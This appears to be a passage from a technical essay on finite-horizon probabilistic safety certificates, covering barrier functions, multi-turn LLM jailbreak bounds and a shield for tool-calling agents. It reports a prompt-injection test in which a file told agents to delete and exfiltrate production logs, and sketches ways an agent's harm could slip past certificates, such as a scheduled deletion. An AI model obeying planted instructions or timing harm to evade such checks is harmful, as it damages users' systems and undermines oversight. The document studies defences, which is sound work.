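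For the car in Gaussian noise, the expected value of B = x² after one step is 0.81x² + 0.01, as calculated earlier, so B rises by at most 0.01 per step on average. If the car starts in the centre, the bound for T steps is 0.01T. This is 50% for 50 steps, but by 100 steps it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

This bound is loose because B rises by the full 0.01 only at the centre. Santoyo and colleagues use a tighter theorem of Kushner's, in which the limit on B's expected change depends on the state. They work in continuous time, but a similar result holds in discrete time. If the expected next value of B is at most (1 − a)B + c, and c is no larger than a, then the risk over T steps is at most 1 − (1 − B(x₀))(1 − c)ᵀ. For the car, this gives a bound of 39% for 50 steps and 63% for 100.

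A better choice of B helps far more. The function B = e^(8(x² − 1)) is 1 at the edges of the lane and only 0.0003 at the centre, and its expected value never rises by more than about 0.00005 per step. The table compares these bounds with a *union bound*, which adds up the probabilities of being outside the lane at each step. If the car could leave the lane and return, the probability of being outside at any given step would never exceed 13 in a million.

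| Bound on the risk of leaving the lane | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = x², simple formula | 50% | none | none |
| B = x², sharper formula | 39% | 63% | almost 100% |
| B = e^(8(x² − 1)), simple formula | 0.3% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Union bound | 0.07% | 0.13% | 1.3% |

The union bound is the tightest here, but it requires the distribution of the car's position at every step, which is easy to calculate only because the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. A certificate requires a calculation for only one step, and it also works in continuous time, where a union bound would have to add up infinitely many moments. Even the union bound becomes useless after about 77,000 steps, or roughly two hours at ten steps a second.

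Santoyo and colleagues also search for a controller that brings the bound below a chosen level, by alternately improving the controller and the certificate. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) extends the method to discrete time. The controller search is harder there because the problem is no longer convex, so the paper uses linear certificates on a limited region.

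### Noise with an unknown distribution

To calculate c exactly, the engineer must know the distribution of the noise. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows the dynamics but has only independent samples of the noise. It also assumes that the noise is bounded, but this assumption matters less than in the infinite-horizon proofs, because here the bound serves only to limit the region outside the safe set where the program must check the certificate.

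One of their methods looks for a set of safe states that no sampled disturbance can push the system out of. With 99.9% confidence, the chance that a new disturbance pushes the system out is at most ε, so a system starting anywhere in the set stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. This bound has the same form as the one for the earlier sampling method for reaching an invariant set, though ε had a different meaning there.

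In their first example, the safe set is a disc and the disturbances lie between −0.6 and 0.6, mostly near zero. The robust invariant set they computed covers 45% of the disc. With ε = 0.01, the sampled set covers 65%, and a system that starts in it stays safe for five steps with probability at least 95%. Over 100 steps, the guaranteed probability falls to 37%. With ε = 0.5, the set covers 86% of the disc, but the guaranteed probability halves at every step. In a predator–prey model, the worst-case method found no invariant set, while the sampling method guaranteed three safe steps with probability 86%.

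Their other method estimates the expected rise of a certificate from the sample and adds a margin for sampling error, which becomes part of c. With a margin of 0.01, B(x₀) + cT reaches 100% within 100 steps, however good the certificate is. In the disc example, c is 0.0007 if the engineer knows the distribution and 0.0107 if the program estimates the rise. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

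For general nonlinear systems, this second method so far guarantees only one step, because its 99.9% confidence applies to each state separately and a trajectory passes through many states that aren't known in advance. But it can work where the first method fails. For a model of a jet engine, the first method found no set even with ε = 0.99, while the second gave useful one-step bounds.

### How many turns of conversation?

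For a language model, a natural unit for the horizon is the conversation turn. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, by Liu, Chong and colleagues, defines *k-turn certified robustness* as the lowest probability, over all permitted adversaries, that all k turns are safe. The adversary can adapt to the conversation so far but may change only a few characters of each reference message (five in the main experiments).

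Let p be the probability that the next turn is safe, in the worst safe state and under the worst permitted edit. The probability that all k turns are safe is at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. It guarantees a 90% probability of safety for at most two turns. No better bound follows from p alone, because pᵏ is exact for a system that draws a new state at random each turn.

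To improve on pᵏ, Liu and colleagues divide conversations into *modes*, clusters of similar dialogue. In their example, a turn that stays within a mode is safe with probability 0.98, and a turn that switches modes is safe with probability 0.7. A conversation of 20 turns with three switches is then safe with probability at least 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%. They compare this with 0.9²⁰, or 12%. But p is the minimum probability of safety over all turns, including switches, so pᵏ is at most 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. Counting switches therefore improves the bound more than the example suggests, provided that something prevents the adversary from forcing a fourth switch.

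Their second improvement does not work. It relies on a property called *safety persistence*, which holds if, with probability at least β, the next turn is safe and keeps at least a given fraction of the current distance from the unsafe region. They prove a bound of βᵏ and present it as better than pᵏ when β is above p. By their own definitions, β can never be above p, because persistence requires the next turn to be safe and to meet a further condition, which cannot be more likely than safety alone. No system can therefore have the values in their illustration, β = 0.98 and p = 0.9.

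The reported estimates for LLaMA-2 are 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p. The β estimate uses 100 samples per mode, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so chance can easily explain the difference. The reported bounds are also higher for a formula combining modes with persistence than for modes alone, for example 0.36 against 0.34 for five turns. However, the combined formula multiplies the mode bound by an extra factor of β for each switch, so it can never give the higher bound.

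They applied the method to six models, none newer than 2024. The measured values come from an attack that moves gradually from a harmless question to a harmful request.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
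| LLaMA-2-7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

Measured safety was 18 to 30 percentage points above the bound. This is weak evidence that the bounds hold in practice, though Liu and colleagues take it as confirmation. A lower bound has to hold against the worst permitted adversary, and this attack followed fixed templates. The proof also covers only small edits, not the whole-message rewrites used in the attack. The estimates behind the bounds are similarly weak because they come from random edits. Even if 99 of 100 random edits leave the model safe, an adversary can choose the unsafe one every time.

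LLaMA-2's measured safety fell from 55% at 5 turns to 38%, 28% and 22% at 10, 15 and 20 turns, so the decline slows as conversations get longer. This slowing does not show that the model becomes harder to attack, because the researchers inserted harmless filler before the attack in the longer tests, which made the extra turns easier for the model to handle safely.

### Certifying an agent from its logs

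For an agent that calls tools, Baheri and Wei bound the probability that it executes an irreversible, harmful call within a task of T calls. They use a *shield*, a filter that lists which calls the agent may make in each state. Besides the earlier assumption that a short list of facts captures everything relevant about the past, the proof assumes that:

- the agent can always stop safely by handing control to a human;
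- the software responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it;
- the engineer knows every possible result of each call, though not how likely each result is.

The program works backwards from the last call, as in the calculation for finite abstractions, and sets the risk in each state to that of the most dangerous permitted call. It estimates the probabilities of each call's results from logs, then uses the worst values within a statistical margin of those estimates. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the program treats the worst possible result as certain. It then removes calls from the permitted list until the risk at the start is within budget.

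The bound holds for every model behind the shield because the calculation always assumes the most dangerous permitted call. An engineer can therefore replace the model without repeating the calculation, as long as the software and permissions stay the same.

Baheri and Wei first tested the shield on a 49-cell grid where moves sometimes slip and a block in the middle is forbidden. From 12,000 logged episodes, the program certified a risk of at most 7.2% over 16 moves. The exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the procedure on 100 new datasets at each of two sample sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified bound.

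A second test used a simulated file system and a limit of ten calls. The logs came from a well-behaved agent and contained no harmful actions. A simpler shield that treated unseen outcomes as impossible certified zero risk, but an adversary whose calls passed through it caused harm every time. The new shield blocked the potentially harmful calls that the logs did not cover, which were only 4.2% of all state-call pairs.

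The researchers then tested this shield on six configurations of small language models and one scripted agent. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% without the shield, and none of the 1,050 episodes run with it was unsafe. Without the shield, one 7-billion-parameter model followed the planted instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked all of its attempts without reducing the share of tasks the model completed. A weaker model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, after a blocked call, it asked for the confirmation it had skipped.

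The certified risk in the file system was zero to two decimal places. If the risk is exactly zero and the shield has closed every route to harm, however long, the permitted calls keep the agent in an invariant set, and the guarantee would have no time limit under the same assumptions. On the grid, the shield cannot remove all risk without stopping the agent, because any move near the forbidden block may slip.

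Where some risk remains, a longer horizon makes two errors larger. The statistical excess in the bound grows at most in proportion to T and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so doubling the horizon may require four times as much data to keep the excess the same. The other error arises if the listed facts don't capture everything about earlier events that affects what happens next. If, for a given state and call, the history can change the probabilities of the results by at most η in total, this error adds at most Tη/2 to the bound. To keep the addition below 1% over 1,000 calls, η must be below 0.00002.

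Baheri and Wei looked for such effects in their logs. The largest difference they found in the file system was 0.08, which would add 0.4 to the bound for ten calls. Chance could easily produce a difference this large, so it isn't evidence of a real effect. But the test cannot exclude an effect large enough to make the certificate useless. They acknowledge that the test can refute a list of facts but never certify one.

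### Renewing a certificate adds its risk again

Wu, Wagner and colleagues suggest renewing their certificates as the system runs, for as long as it stays in the certified set. Each renewal gives a valid bound for the next period, but the risk accumulates with each one. If an operator renews a 99% guarantee every month, the guaranteed probability of ten years without a violation is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, even though the guarantee for the coming month is 99% at every renewal.

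*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about controllers that look only one moment ahead. If the noise is unbounded, such a controller can keep the system safe with high probability at each moment while the risk accumulates. Its method instead controls the probability of staying safe over a longer window. This is an improvement, but if the window moves forward with the clock, risk can still accumulate from one window to the next.

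A renewal also depends on where the system is at the time. With the exponential certificate, a car's starting risk allowance is 0.03% in the centre of the lane and 5.6% at 0.8. The predictive controllers described earlier avoid both problems by ending every plan in a terminal set, from which another safe plan always exists.

### Many copies

Risk accumulates across parallel runs just as it does across consecutive ones. On the grid, the certificate allows up to 72 expected failures in 1,000 tasks, while the exact worst-case risk gives 9 expected failures. To keep the chance of any failure in a million tasks below 1%, an operator would generally need a certified risk of about 10⁻⁸ per task.

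Logs can hardly provide enough data to establish a number that small. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and the program estimates the probabilities for 100 such calls with 95% confidence overall. Reducing the allowance for sampling error to 10⁻⁸ would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ observations of each call, by the formula in Baheri and Wei. To certify such a low risk, the shield would in practice have to block every call that could directly cause harm.

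Copies may also fail together, for example if the same malicious file reaches a thousand agents. The 5% chance that the logs were misleading also does not average out across copies, because every copy's certificate relies on the same logs.

### Harm after the last step

The action that makes a violation unavoidable may come long before the violation itself. Suppose an agent limited to ten calls uses its last one to schedule a job that deletes a database next month. The database is intact when the task ends, so the run would count as safe under a certificate that defines harm as a missing database.

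Baheri and Wei partly avoid this problem because they count a destructive call as unsafe as soon as it executes. The engineer still has to recognise which calls are destructive, including indirect ones such as scheduling a job. A backward calculation over T calls also assigns no risk to a call that can lead to harm only after more than T further calls. In the file system, for example, harm can result from obtaining write access to a production directory without confirmation and then writing to it. If a task ended between these two calls, its record would show no harm, but the next task would begin one call away from harm. The original certificate assumes a different starting state, so it would not cover the next task.

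Stopping can also cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving records between databases may leave both unusable, even though halting counts as safe in the proof. A limit on the number of calls does not limit how much the agent does if one call can start a script that runs a thousand commands.

### How long are the certified runs?

The certified lengths above are 5 to 20 turns of conversation, 10 or 16 actions by an agent, and 3 or 5 steps of a system with unknown noise. Agents can already run for much longer. The backup instruction that some agents overlooked came 84 messages before the request to delete the file, and MAKER's puzzle took more than a million steps. Certifying a million-step run with a total risk of 1% requires an average risk of about 10⁻⁸ per step. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take about 300 million independent steps without a failure.

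*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to produce evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The standards would be at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, which has to work for years. A confidence level means little here without a duration. 99% confidence in a task of 16 calls allows an average risk of about 6 in 10,000 per call. For an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day, the same confidence over ten years of service allows about 3 in a billion.
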